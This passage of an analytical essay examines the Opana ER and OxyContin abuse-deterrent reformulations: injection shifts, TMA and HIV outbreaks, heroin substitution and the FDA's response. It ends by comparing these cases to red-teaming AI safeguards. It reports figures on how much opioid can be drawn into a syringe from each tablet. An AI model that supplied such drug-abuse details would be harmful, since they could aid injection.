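Oxymorphone was a risky drug to protect in this way because only about 10 percent of a swallowed dose reaches the bloodstream. According to Brooks (2017), *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA® ER*, 10 milligrams of oxymorphone by mouth relieves as much pain as 1 milligram by injection, while for morphine the ratio is only three to one. People who can no longer snort oxymorphone therefore lose most of the drug if they swallow it instead, and they gain a lot if they inject it. The FDA also knew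 of anecdotal reports from the 1960s and 1970s that people injected oxymorphone, which Endo had sold as tablets under another name until 1982.

### What the tests showed for each route

The new tablet did well in Endo's snorting trial, in which 38 recreational users snorted 7.5 milligrams of oxymorphone, either as manipulated tablet or as pure powder. Average drug liking was 70.3 for the tablet and 87.8 for the powder, so the tablet reduced liking above neutral by about 46 percent. Peak blood levels of oxymorphone were less than half as high with the tablet, and typically came after an hour and a half instead of 15 minutes. RoxyBond and OxyContin both earned claims of deterring snorting with average reductions in liking of only about a third. The comparison somewhat favors Opana ER, since it is probably easier to show a reduction against pure powder than against a crushed conventional tablet.

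The injection results were much worse. In laboratory tests that Endo submitted in July 2010, chemists tried to draw the opioid from each tablet into a syringe. They recovered 26 percent of it from the new tablet, which was meant to deter injection, and 0.4 percent from the original, which had turned into a clotted gel. This was a single comparison under one set of conditions, so it doesn't prove that the new tablet was easier to inject in general.

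The amount was also large enough to matter. The strongest tablet held 40 milligrams, and 26 percent of that is about 10 milligrams, while someone who swallowed the whole tablet would absorb about 4. In a small pilot study, six people who snorted 7.5 milligrams of pure oxymorphone gave it an average liking score of 96 out of 100. In 2016, FDA chemists got as much as 79 percent of the opioid into a syringe, more than Endo's chemists had.

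### The refusals of May 2013

The FDA had approved the new tablet without deterrence wording on its label. Endo asked for that wording again in February 2013, with early data on abuse since the tablet's release. On May 10 the FDA rejected this request and the petition against generics, less than a month after it had given Purdue both deterrence wording and protection from generics.

*FDA Determines Original OPANA ER Not Discontinued for Safety Reasons* (Karst, 2013) quotes the agency's reasons. The FDA agreed that the new tablet was harder to crush, but people could still defeat its slow release by cutting, grinding or chewing it, and could still prepare it for snorting with common tools. It added that, according to some data, the new version "can more easily be prepared for injection" than the old one. The FDA also found the evidence from after the tablet's release too weak to use. *In Shift,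 FDA Denies Endo Petition to Ban Generic Painkiller* (Gaffney, 2013) lists the defects in that evidence, including small samples, confusion between products, and a starting rate of abuse that may have been artificially high.

Endo replied that approving copies without deterrent properties would significantly increase prescription drug abuse. Harold Rogers, the Kentucky congressman who chaired the committee that set the FDA's budget, also objected publicly. The FDA was right to resist this pressure, because granting the petition would have left patients with only the new tablet, based on benefits that Endo hadn't demonstrated.

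The FDA left the new tablet on sale for four more years, which is harder to defend. Refusing a claim stops a company from advertising a benefit, but it doesn't protect anyone from a tablet that may be easier to inject. By May 2013 the agency had known for months that people who injected the new tablet were falling ill.

### Blood clots from an inactive ingredient

In August 2012, about six months after the new tablet reached the market, Tennessee health officials alerted other states to an unusual illness among people who injected it. The patients had thrombotic microangiopathy (TMA), a disorder in which clots form in the smallest blood vessels. The clots use up the platelets needed for clotting elsewhere, tear red blood cells apart and can damage organs, especially the kidneys. The FDA issued a public warning on October 11, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) followed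 on October 26.

Investigators identified 15 patients in northeastern Tennessee, none of whom died, and compared them with 28 other people. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse*, the CDC's report on the outbreak, gave an odds ratio of 35, meaning that the odds of having injected the new Opana ER were 35 times as high among the patients. Seven of the 15 also had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that could distort the comparison. Of the other eight, seven had injected Opana ER, against 8 of the 28 people in the comparison group, which gives an odds ratio of 17.5. With so few patients, the true ratio could lie anywhere from 1.8 to 166, but even 1.8 would mean higher odds among the patients.

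By June 2016 the FDA had counted 59 reports of TMA in people who injected Opana ER. Its researchers then injected guinea pigs with only the tablet's inactive ingredients. The injections broke down the animals' red blood cells and damaged their kidneys, and larger doses did more harm. The researchers attributed this mainly to the polyethylene oxide, which Endo had added to deter abuse.

That explanation doesn't account for why the FDA received far fewer reports of TMA for other opioids with deterrent designs that also contain polyethylene oxide. The molecules may differ in size between products, or users may prepare the tablets differently. The illness also clustered geographically. Of the 30 most recent reports, 17 came from North Carolina, and investigators saw no TMA in the much larger group of people injecting Opana ER in southern Indiana.

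### HIV in Scott County

Scott County, Indiana, which is rural and has about 24,000 people, had recorded only five HIV infections from 2004 through 2013, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In January 2015 state health workers traced 11 new infections there. By April 21 the number had reached 135, as Conrad, Bradley and colleagues (2015) reported in *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone*. Most of these people lived in a single community of 4,200. The count eventually reached 181. Of those people, 159 had injected extended-release oxymorphone in the previous year, according to MDedge's *Indiana HIV outbreak linked to injection use of oxymorphone*. About nine in ten also had hepatitis C.

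From June to September 2015, researchers held private interviews with 25 people in the county who injected drugs and ran focus groups with 31. Opana ER was the main drug for 22 of the 25. Several, including one who told the interviewers "I'd rather snort than shoot," said they started injecting after they found that they couldn't crush the new tablet. They had been snorting OxyContin or the old Opana ER and wanted to hold off withdrawal.

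These accounts show that the new tablet led some people to inject, but they don't show how many, because the researchers interviewed only people who had injected drugs in the past year. The sample left out anyone who had reacted to the new tablet by swallowing it, changing drugs or quitting.

Brooks also explained why HIV spread so fast. People typically injected on three to seven occasions a day, with two to four injections each time, or 6 to 28 injections a day. They injected this often partly because oxymorphone wears off quickly and leaves severe withdrawal, and partly because the new tablet's gel made it impossible to fit a dose into one syringe. A tablet cost about $200 on the street, so two or three people would pool their money for a quarter of one and use the same equipment.

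State law made matters worse. Syringe exchange was illegal in Indiana at the time, according to *Harm reduction in the USA*, a review of research on reducing the dangers of drug use. The state declared a public health emergency on March 26, 2015, and then allowed a syringe program.

TMA and HIV are separate harms, and both are distinct from the higher overdose risk of injecting any opioid. TMA came from the polyethylene oxide in the new tablet, and would have affected even a person who injected the tablet alone with a sterile syringe. HIV spread because the tablet encouraged more injections in a place where people shared equipment, which carried infected blood from one person to another. An infected person could then pass the virus to others, including people who had never used Opana ER.

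### The size of the shift

In March 2013, two years before the outbreak, surveillance data seemed to show that the new tablet was working. Dart (2013), in *Abuse Deterrent Formulations of Prescription Opioid Analgesics*, told the FDA that poison center calls about Opana ER abuse had fallen by 68 percent relative to population. Calls about non-oral abuse had fallen by 71 percent, and so had calls about oral abuse. The drop in oral abuse calls is odd because the tablet's design does nothing to stop people from swallowing it. Dart had only nine months of data, and the non-oral figure combined snorting with injection.

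For the 2017 meeting, FDA staff had three more years of data and separated abuse by route. Dart's organization, the RADARS System, supplied the figures below. The "before" period is 2010 and 2011 in the poison center rows and the second half of 2011 in the treatment rows. The "after" period is July 2013 to June 2016 in both.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poison center calls about Opana ER abuse that involved snorting or inhaling | 34% | 21% |
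| Poison center calls about Opana ER abuse that involved injection | 7% | 29% |
| People entering treatment who abused Opana ER and injected it, as a share of all who abused it | 17.2% | 38.1% |
| People entering treatment who had injected Opana ER in the past month, as a share of everyone surveyed | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The poison center counts show how a combined figure can mislead. Calls about snorting or inhaling dropped from 98 in two years to 39 in three, while calls about injection rose from 19 to 53. Added together and converted to yearly averages, non-oral calls fell by almost half, from about 58 to 31. Injection calls nearly doubled over the same period, from about 10 a year to 18. (An AI developer that counts all misuse together could likewise miss a move from common, minor abuses to rarer and more dangerous ones.)

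The FDA also compared Opana ER with generic extended-release oxymorphone, immediate-release oxymorphone, extended-release morphine and two forms of oxycodone, using the treatment assessments that provided the best evidence on OxyContin. Abuse of Opana ER shifted from snorting to injection, and abuse of the other drugs did not change in a similar way. The pattern held in Tennessee, in the rest of the country, and at the 53 sites that contributed data in every quarter.

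Whether more people were abusing Opana ER in the first place is much less certain. The counts in the FDA's slides give the following rates for abuse by any route:

| Sites | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76% | 1.00% |
| Tennessee only | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| All except Tennessee | 0.58% | 0.29% |
| The 53 constant sites | 0.65% | 1.04% |

The overall rate rose by about a third even though it fell both in Tennessee and elsewhere. It rose because Tennessee's share of the assessments grew from about 2 percent to about 12 percent, and abuse of Opana ER was far more common there. Even at the constant sites, a change in how many people each clinic assessed could alter the result. Another 532 people in the later period reported abusing the old tablet, which Endo had stopped selling, and many of them had probably misidentified what they took. These data can't settle whether the new tablet reduced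 or increased abuse overall, but they are much better evidence of how people took it.

### Would injection have risen anyway?

The best argument in Endo's favor is that people were already turning to injection before the company changed the tablet. The treatment assessments show that injection of Opana ER was rising before 2012. In a study of a hepatitis C outbreak in New York State in 2011, 58 people reported injecting Opana, more than reported injecting any other prescription opioid.

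Evidence from generic copies of the old tablet also suggests that the new design was not the main reason for injecting. The generics went on sale in January 2013, and people could still crush them. If the new design were the main reason, users of the generics should mostly have kept snorting. Many did, and the generics had the highest rate of snorting per tablet dispensed, but their injection rate was about the same as that of the new Opana ER.

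This comparison weakens the case against the new tablet less than it seems to. Someone who learned to inject because of the new tablet might keep injecting when a generic was available. People also confused the products. In the treatment program survey, reported abuse of immediate-release Opana was 210 cases per 100,000 units dispensed, compared with 1.5 for Opana ER. The FDA considered the first figure implausible and thought some people had mistaken other oxymorphone tablets for immediate-release Opana.

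Local conditions also mattered. Tennessee, which accounted for most of the increase in injection, had 18.5 prescriptions for extended-release oxymorphone per 1,000 residents in 2015, nearly twice the rate of any other state. In Scott County, nearly all the HIV samples that researchers sequenced were closely related, which suggests that the virus spread quickly through one network of people who injected together. Most other places where people injected the same tablet had no comparable HIV outbreak. Some people in Scott County had turned to Opana ER only after OxyContin became hard to crush, so OxyContin's redesign affected them as well as Endo's.

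The FDA's epidemiologists found compelling evidence that the reformulation had caused a shift from snorting to injection among people who abused Opana ER. They thought it unclear whether injection had risen more than it would have without the new tablet. Both conclusions seem right. The first concerns the mix of routes, which every source measured in roughly the same way, while the second requires knowing what would have happened in a few Appalachian communities if Endo had kept the old tablet.

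### The vote and the withdrawal

In January 2016, Endo asked the FDA a third time for a deterrence claim, this time only for snorting. The FDA, by then worried about injection, planned a public meeting but canceled it after Endo withdrew the request in August. The cancellation delayed public review until March 13 and 14, 2017, when two advisory committees met to discuss the tablet's safety. They voted 18 to 8, with one abstention, that the benefits of the reformulated Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks.

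Endo (2017) pointed out that more than half of the panel's members preferred to keep the tablet on the market with tighter restrictions, so the vote was not a clear call for a ban. Pink Sheet's *Opana ER Looking At REMS* also described the panel as split between removal and restrictions.

On June 8 the FDA asked Endo to remove the tablet. The FDA (2017) said this was the first time it had tried to take an opioid painkiller off the market because of the public health consequences of abuse. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug center, said in the announcement that injection of the reformulated tablet had "resulted in a serious disease outbreak". She did not mention that the agency's own epidemiologists had been less confident, since people might have injected the old tablet instead.

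Endo argued that the FDA's request gave no reason to doubt the tablet's safety or effectiveness for patients who took it as prescribed. This was true, but the FDA was concerned about people who abused the tablet and those they might infect. Patients in pain could use other extended-release opioids, so the tablet would have needed an advantage over them to justify an additional risk, and its deterrent design was supposed to provide one.

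Endo agreed on July 6 to withdraw the tablet, stop making it immediately and stop shipping it after September 1, according to Pink Sheet's *Opana ER*. The FDA's request covered this hard-to-crush tablet but not generic versions of the original, which were still on sale at the time of the March meeting. Those generics were easy to crush, and people injected them about as often. TMA is one good reason to treat the two differently, since the old formulation contained no polyethylene oxide.

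### Which tests could have caught it

In its final guidance, the FDA warned that deterring snorting alone might push users toward injection. It issued the guidance six days after Indiana declared its emergency and more than three years after it approved the new Opana ER. Much of the evidence needed to apply the warning predated the guidance.

Testing each route separately was not enough, because each test compared the new tablet with another product. Endo could show that people liked snorting the new tablet less than snorting pure oxymorphone, but not what they would do next. Ranking the routes for the new tablet itself would have been more useful. Swallowing delivered about a tenth of the drug, snorting had become slow and less enjoyable, and injection could deliver a large dose at once. James Tolliver, an FDA pharmacologist, combined these facts for the 2017 meeting and concluded that they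 might have predicted a shift to injection among some users. This is easier to see in hindsight, but the absorption data and the results of Endo's own syringe test were both available before the FDA approved the tablet.

Even so, anyone relying on laboratory results alone would have expected the wrong product to be injected. When Endo tested the new Opana ER alongside the reformulated OxyContin, its chemists recovered 26 to 40 percent of the opioid from Opana ER and 42 to 46 percent from OxyContin. Yet poison center calls showed no similar shift to injection after OxyContin was reformulated.

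The users' existing habits are a likely explanation. In the 2009 data from Butler and colleagues, most people who abused extended-release oxycodone swallowed it whole, but only a quarter of those who abused extended-release oxymorphone did. Unlike many OxyContin users, most Opana ER users didn't already have another way of taking the drug that satisfied them. The paper came out in October 2011, two months before the FDA approved the new Opana ER. A reviewer who read it alongside the laboratory results could have predicted the direction of the shift, though not its size.

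Estimating the size of the shift to injection would have required studying users' choices. Endo could have asked people who snorted Opana ER what they would do if they no longer could. Their answers would have been rough, since people often misjudge what they will do in withdrawal, but they could still have justified releasing the tablet in a few areas first and tracking each route separately. The choice of areas would have mattered. Endo's main study after release drew on hundreds of treatment sites, but it had none in Indiana and only ten assessments from neighboring Kentucky.

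Detecting TMA required a toxicity test that injected the tablet's ingredients, like the one the FDA eventually ran on guinea pigs. Studies of users' choices would not have revealed it. The agency's database of inactive ingredients listed polyethylene oxide only for products that people swallow, which makes sense for a tablet used as directed. But Endo designed this tablet expecting that some people would try to inject it, so the company and the FDA had good reason to find out what would happen to those who succeeded.

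No test of the tablet could have predicted the HIV outbreak, which also depended on the drug's price, syringe laws and the arrival of the virus. But health officials could have used signs such as hepatitis C infections and a lack of clean syringes to identify places where a rise in injection would be especially dangerous.

At the 2017 meeting, some advisers wanted the FDA to prioritize deterring injection over deterring other routes, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Strategy On Abuse-Deterrent Opioids Needs Rethinking, Panelists Say*. This implies that, for a drug that works poorly when swallowed, a company that can't make the tablet hard to inject may do less harm by leaving it easy to snort.

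## Substitution: from OxyContin to heroin

After Endo made Opana ER hard to crush, many users kept taking the same drug by a more dangerous route. Some OxyContin users instead switched from the redesigned tablet to heroin. Leaving a protected product for another one is called substitution. Researchers who count only OxyContin abuse, as in most of the FDA-required studies, would record a person who switched to heroin as a success.

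US heroin deaths had been fairly steady for a decade when Purdue replaced the old OxyContin in August 2010. Between 2010 and 2014, the death rate more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Most economists who have studied the question think the new tablet led some users to switch to heroin. Estimates of how much of the rise in deaths it caused range from none to most.

### Comparing states by their exposure

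Purdue changed the tablet in every state at once, so no state still had the old one for comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compares states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. If the new tablet led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

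They measured this exposure with a national household survey that asks whether people have used OxyContin in the past year without a prescription or only for the feeling it caused. The economists call this misuse, but it includes what the FDA calls abuse. Averaged over 2004 to 2009, the rate ranged from 0.26 percent of people in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island.

The basic model is

D(i, t) = a(i) + b(t) + e(t) × M(i)

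where D(i, t) is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state i in year t, and M(i) is the state's misuse rate before the change, in percent. The term a(i) absorbs lasting differences between states, and b(t) absorbs anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a fall in the price of heroin. That leaves e(t), the additional deaths that go with one more percentage point of earlier misuse, compared with 2009. If the new tablet caused a switch to heroin, e(t) should stay near zero until 2010 and then climb.

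Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse predicted neither the level of heroin deaths nor their growth. From 2011, heroin deaths grew faster in the states with more misuse, and the gap widened each year through 2013. OxyContin misuse fell by nearly half in the states where it had been most common and rose slightly where it had been least common.

The design assumes that heroin deaths would have kept moving in parallel across these states if Purdue had not replaced the old tablet. The matching trends before 2010 make this plausible, but they don't rule out another change that affected the same states at about the same time.

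### The estimates and how well they hold up

Alpert and colleagues' main estimate is that each additional percentage point in a state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the reformulation led to about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. No two states differed by a full point, but Rhode Island's misuse rate was 0.89 points higher than Illinois's. The estimate therefore implies that the heroin death rate rose by about 2.2 per 100,000 more in Rhode Island than in Illinois. This is a large effect, since the average rate before the reformulation was only about 1 per 100,000.

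The table shows how the estimate changes when they leave out certain states or measure misuse differently.

| Version of the analysis | Additional heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013, per percentage point of misuse |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.5 |
| Without Florida | 2.7 |
| Without Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia | 2.2 |
| Western states only | 2.7 |
| Misuse measured in 2004–2005 only | 2.7 |
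| Misuse measured in 2008–2009 only | 1.3 |
| Misuse in 2008–2009, corrected with the 2004–2005 survey | 5.2 |

Removing Florida matters because the state began closing its pill mills at about the same time, and some of their customers came from Kentucky and West Virginia. Excluding all three states barely changes the estimate. The estimate is also similar in the West, where few of Florida's pills went, although it is much less precise there.

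The last three rows are less reassuring. Only about one person in 150 reported misusing OxyContin in a typical state, so each state's rate depends on a small number of answers. Random error in these rates usually makes an effect look too small. The correction in the last row is meant to undo this, and it makes the estimate four times as large. The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size depends heavily on how one handles the noise in the survey.

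Other checks tested rival explanations. Heroin prices didn't fall more in the exposed states, the recession of 2008 to 2010 didn't hit them harder, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern. The most useful check controlled for each state's misuse of prescription painkillers in general, and only OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in heroin deaths. If policies aimed at all opioids, such as prescription databases, had caused the rise, it should have been largest where painkiller misuse of every kind was common.

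Alpert and colleagues also estimated the national effect by setting every state's earlier misuse to zero in their model. The heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013, but they estimated that it would have risen by only 21 percent in that scenario. They concluded that the new tablet caused as much as 80 percent of the increase. That figure depends on extending a straight line well beyond the data, because no state had a misuse rate near zero.

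Alpert and colleagues' results for all overdose deaths were too imprecise to show a change in either direction. Deaths from drugs like oxycodone seemed to fall somewhat in the exposed states, and deaths from heroin and fentanyl rose. They took this to mean that switching had eliminated the benefit of the new tablet. A safer conclusion is that they found no sign of a benefit in the first three years.

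### Dating the change to the month

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, first estimated when trends in prescription opioid use and heroin deaths changed. For each month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011, they fitted one curve to the period before it and another to the period after it, then chose the month with the clearest break. For heroin deaths, this was September 2010, a month after Purdue switched to the reformulated tablets. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August. None of the seven other opioids they checked had a significant downward break in the same quarter, which suggests that the shock was specific to oxycodone.

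The dates match impressively well, but slightly more closely than expected. Pharmacies were still selling old stock, and Evans and colleagues themselves say that heroin users who die of an overdose typically do so five to ten years after they start. The method estimates the month when a trend most likely began to change, so it doesn't show that deaths jumped in September.

Evans and colleagues then sorted the states into four groups, by whether they were above or below the median in oxycodone shipments and in heroin deaths before the change. They used earlier heroin deaths as a sign of how easily people could buy the drug. Heroin deaths accelerated most in the states above the median on both measures. In those states, the increase after August 2010 was fast enough to double the earlier death rate in about a year and a half.

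This comparison is weaker than it looks because if heroin deaths had doubled everywhere for some unrelated reason, the states that started with the highest death rates would still have had the largest increase per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues' design doesn't have this problem, because their high-misuse and low-misuse states started with about the same heroin death rate.

The paper's best-known claim is that a heroin death replaced each prevented opioid death. This claim rests on the combined total of heroin and opioid deaths, which showed no statistically significant break in 2010. That result is consistent with one-for-one replacement, but also with a modest net increase or decrease in deaths that the test couldn't detect.

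Through 2012, combined deaths grew more slowly than before in three of the four groups of states. In the fourth, which had high oxycodone shipments and an established heroin market, they grew slightly faster, if anything. Among states with high oxycodone shipments, the difference between those with more heroin and those with less was statistically significant. So the new tablet may have saved lives where heroin was hard to find. That benefit is less clear when the analysis includes 2013 and 2014, after fentanyl had begun to spread.

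### Fentanyl, cocaine and infectious disease

The early studies ended before most of the deaths from illicit fentanyl. From 2009 to 2017, the overdose death rate rose by 27 per 100,000 people in the ten worst-affected states and by less than 1 in the ten least affected, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the exposure design to 2017 to see whether the 2010 reformulation helped explain later overdose deaths. Heroin deaths kept growing faster in the exposed states until 2016. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, began to show the same pattern in 2013, and cocaine deaths did so after a similar delay.

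They expressed the results for a state whose earlier OxyContin misuse was 0.23 percentage points higher, a typical difference between states. In 2017 such a state had 4.5 more synthetic opioid deaths per 100,000 people, 1.3 more cocaine deaths and 4.7 more overdose deaths in total. (The first two figures overlap, because many people who died had taken both drugs.)

They argue that the new tablet sent customers to illegal sellers, who met the growing demand by stretching heroin with cheap fentanyl. Some fentanyl would then have ended up in cocaine, or users would have combined the two. Cocaine deaths that didn't involve a synthetic opioid hardly changed, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the new tablet harmed people who had never used OxyContin.

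Powell and Pacula used the same method of setting exposure to zero to estimate that the new tablet had raised the national overdose death rate by 14 percent in 2013 and more than doubled it by 2017. The second figure is much more doubtful because it implies that overdose deaths would have declined after 2010 if Purdue had kept the old tablet. Powell and Pacula concede that this implied decline may result from extrapolating too far.

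Over seven years, other differences between states could also matter. Evans and colleagues note, for instance, that heroin was traditionally a white powder east of the Mississippi and black tar west of it. Fentanyl is easier to mix into a powder, so it could have spread faster in the East even if OxyContin had not been reformulated. Powell and Pacula's additional controls covered population size, race, age and the share of residents born abroad, but not the type of heroin.

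Because people often inject heroin, switching to it can spread disease even when the number of deaths stays the same. Powell and Pacula cite their 2019 study with Alpert, which linked the reformulation to the rise in hepatitis C. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) reports that later research found further signs of increased injection and blood-borne disease. Unlike the HIV outbreak in Scott County, this harm came through a different drug, so a company that monitored only how people took its own tablet would have missed it.

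A larger illegal market may also bring violence. *The Effects of OxyContin Reformulation on Homicides* (Tan, 2024) used the same differences between states and found that the reformulation led to more homicides, with the strongest effect among victims aged 15 to 24.

### What users said they did

State death rates can't show whether the people who died of heroin overdoses had once used OxyContin, but surveys of users can help. Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis asked people in treatment how they had responded to the new tablet, and both groups of economists cite the answers. A third had replaced OxyContin with another drug, and 70 percent of that third, or about 23 percent of the whole sample, had chosen heroin. Only 3 percent had stopped using drugs. The sample was small. Alpert and colleagues put it at 153 people, and Evans and colleagues put it at 244.

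People who enter treatment tend to have more serious problems than other users. In the national household survey, by contrast, fewer than 1 percent of people who had used painkillers recreationally in the past year said they had ever used heroin, based on data from late 2010 to 2014. Yet 79 percent of current heroin users had started on painkillers. Both figures can be true because painkiller users outnumbered heroin users by about ten to one at the end of the period. Even if only a tiny share of painkiller users switched, they could add a lot to a small heroin market.

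Users' accounts also show how hard it is to single out one cause. *The effects of opioid policy changes* (Dickson-Gomez, Krechel et al., 2022) examined why people had moved from pills to heroin, fentanyl or injection. Deterrent tablets were in force alongside prescription databases, pain clinic laws, limits on the length of prescriptions and discipline for doctors who prescribed too much. Someone who could no longer get a prescription and found that the tablets on the street wouldn't crush might reasonably give both as reasons for switching.

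### Was heroin rising anyway?

Heroin use had begun to grow before 2010, and in a 2016 review Wilson Compton and colleagues argued that the new tablet therefore couldn't be the main cause. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but reply that this doesn't explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010, which seems right.

A better version of the objection is that heroin sellers may have sought out places where many people already misused pills. Heroin deaths would then have risen most in those places even with the old OxyContin still on sale. Evans and colleagues describe how Mexican suppliers moved into suburbs and rural areas, sometimes delivering to customers who ordered by telephone. The inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram of heroin fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012. Alpert and colleagues' check on prices only partly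 addresses this objection, because heroin can become much easier to buy without becoming cheaper.

Florida's crackdown on pill mills may also explain part of the rise in heroin deaths. In states with few links to the pill mills, Evans and colleagues dated the break in heroin deaths to August 2010. In the states with the most links, the clearest break came in October 2011, when the crackdown took full effect. They calculated that the crackdown could explain at most a quarter of the increase in the linked states. A study of West Virginia, *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (2024), gives more weight to the general fall in prescription opioid supplies, which may have driven many people to illegal opioids.

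### The dispute over generic oxycodone

The most serious challenge came in 2021, when *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth) drew on federal records of pill sales by manufacturer, which a court had recently made public. OxyContin made up 68 percent of oxycodone sales by weight in 2002, but its share had fallen to 18 percent by 2006 and never went above 35 percent through 2014. Most of the other oxycodone sold was generic, which people could still crush after 2010. Earlier researchers had assumed that OxyContin still dominated the market.

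Zhang and Guth compared 379 metropolitan areas and estimated each area's exposure to OxyContin and to generic oxycodone separately. In areas with high OxyContin misuse, increased sales of generic oxycodone replaced about 68 percent of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose where exposure to generics had been high. Exposure to OxyContin predicted heroin deaths, as in the earlier result, only when Zhang and Guth left generics out of the model. They concluded that the new tablet had no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths.

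This weakens part of the earlier evidence. Evans and colleagues measured exposure by shipments of all oxycodone, and Alpert and colleagues used a similar measure in one of their checks. Since most of that oxycodone wasn't OxyContin, those results fit Zhang and Guth's account about as well as they fit the original one.

But Zhang and Guth's own measure of generic misuse is rough. The household survey didn't ask about generic oxycodone, so they used answers about Percocet, Percodan and Tylox, reasoning that people call generic pills "Percs". They also had to use lifetime misuse, which includes people who took a few pills decades ago. They multiplied these state rates by local sales, assuming that people misuse the same share of pills everywhere in a state. Areas with a lot of OxyContin usually had a lot of generic oxycodone too, which makes it hard to separate their effects with any model.

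Later work mostly supports a link between OxyContin and heroin. Powell and Pacula got broadly similar results using data on OxyContin shipments alone, although some estimates were smaller and less precise. Graham and colleagues also found the earlier pattern using OxyContin shipments. Neither result settles the argument with Zhang and Guth, who expect OxyContin to predict heroin deaths whenever a model leaves out generic oxycodone. Powell and Pacula controlled only for painkiller misuse in general, and Graham and colleagues' main model doesn't include generic oxycodone among its other opioids.

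Graham and colleagues added the original Opana ER as a step between OxyContin and heroin. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months between the two reformulations, and the increase equaled about 41 percent of the fall in OxyContin use. The increase made up for nearly all of the fall in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but only about 3 percent of it in Maine, New Hampshire and Hawaii. When Endo reformulated Opana ER in 2012, heroin deaths rose further in states where people had turned to the drug. They estimated that, without the shift to Opana ER, heroin deaths would have grown by up to 33 percent less between 2009 and 2016 in states with the same earlier use of OxyContin.

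They also pointed out a limit of every study with this design. OxyContin misuse was still growing in most of the country in 2010. Comparing states with more and less misuse can suggest what would have happened if Purdue had reformulated OxyContin earlier or later, when fewer or more people were misusing it. It probably can't show what would have happened without the reformulation, which is what the 80 percent figure is meant to show.

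Together, the studies make it likely that the new tablet moved some people to heroin, some of them by way of other pills. The users' own answers are important evidence because they don't depend on comparing states. The national totals are much less certain. The 80 percent figure is best treated as an upper estimate from one model, and Zhang and Guth's estimate of zero as a sign of how much the result depends on what else the model includes.

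### When switching outweighs the benefit

A simple calculation, which doesn't come from any of these studies, shows what the new tablet had to achieve. Suppose a number of people leave a product because of its new design. Each of them faced a yearly harm of h0 before, such as the risk of a fatal overdose. A share s of them move to a substitute with a yearly harm of h1, and the others quit. Average harm per person who left goes from h0 to s × h1, so it falls only if

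s < h0 ÷ h1

If the substitute is twice as harmful, fewer than 50 percent of those who leave may switch to it. The limit tightens quickly as the substitute gets worse:

| Harm of the substitute compared with the original | Harm falls only if fewer than this share switch |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3.3 times | 30% |
| 5 times | 20% |

The third row uses Evans and colleagues' estimates that about 0.15 percent of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5 percent of heroin users. In Cicero and Ellis's survey, about 64 percent of those who gave up OxyContin switched to heroin, more than twice the 30 percent limit.

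That comparison probably makes the new tablet look worse than it was. People in treatment were more likely to switch than other users were. And people who crushed OxyContin presumably died more often than the average recreational user, so heroin would have been less than 3.3 times as dangerous for them. On the other hand, the calculation treats everyone who didn't choose heroin as having quit, when most of them moved to other opioids. It also treats h1 as fixed. If fentanyl doubled the death rate among heroin users, the limit would drop from 30 to 15 percent, even for people who had switched years earlier. (For someone whom one AI model refuses, h1 would depend on how much help the next model gives.)

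Evans and colleagues' results by state fit this condition. In states where heroin was scarce, s was presumably low, and combined deaths slowed. The same tablet can therefore reduce harm in one state and increase it in another.

The condition leaves out people who never start because the product is harder to abuse. Let L be the number who leave and P the number who would otherwise have taken up the old product by now, at a yearly harm of h0 each. Total harm then falls if

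P × h0 > L × (s × h1 − h0)

For example, if the substitute is twice as harmful and 75 percent of those who leave switch to it, the right-hand side is half of L × h0, so the design would need to keep one person from starting for every two who leave. Anyone who starts on heroin instead doesn't count toward P.

In the American Economic Association's *The heroin balloon* (2018), Alpert suggested that the new tablet might reduce the number of people who start abusing opioids, even though existing users had switched to heroin. Powell and Pacula looked for signs of this in treatment records up to 2017 and found none. First-time admissions for heroin treatment rose more in the exposed states. Many people take years to seek treatment, so these admissions aren't a direct count of new users, but a large drop in new users should have begun to show by 2017.

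Evans and colleagues roughly estimated the long-run gain at about 120 fewer deaths a year. Powell and Pacula's estimate works out to almost 38,000 additional deaths in 2017 alone. Even if that figure is ten times too high, the gain would take about 30 years to offset that year's additional deaths.

A design like this is most likely to help if introduced early, when few people depend on the old product and many potential users haven't tried it. Alpert and colleagues suggest that it might work better in countries whose opioid problems are only beginning. Purdue reformulated OxyContin 14 years after introducing it.

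## Testing AI safeguards before release

AI developers attack their own safeguards before they release a model, much as drug companies attack their own tablets. The results are hard to interpret. If a red team needs seven hours to get dangerous help out of a model, nobody can tell from that number alone whether the model is safe enough to release. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that linking that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

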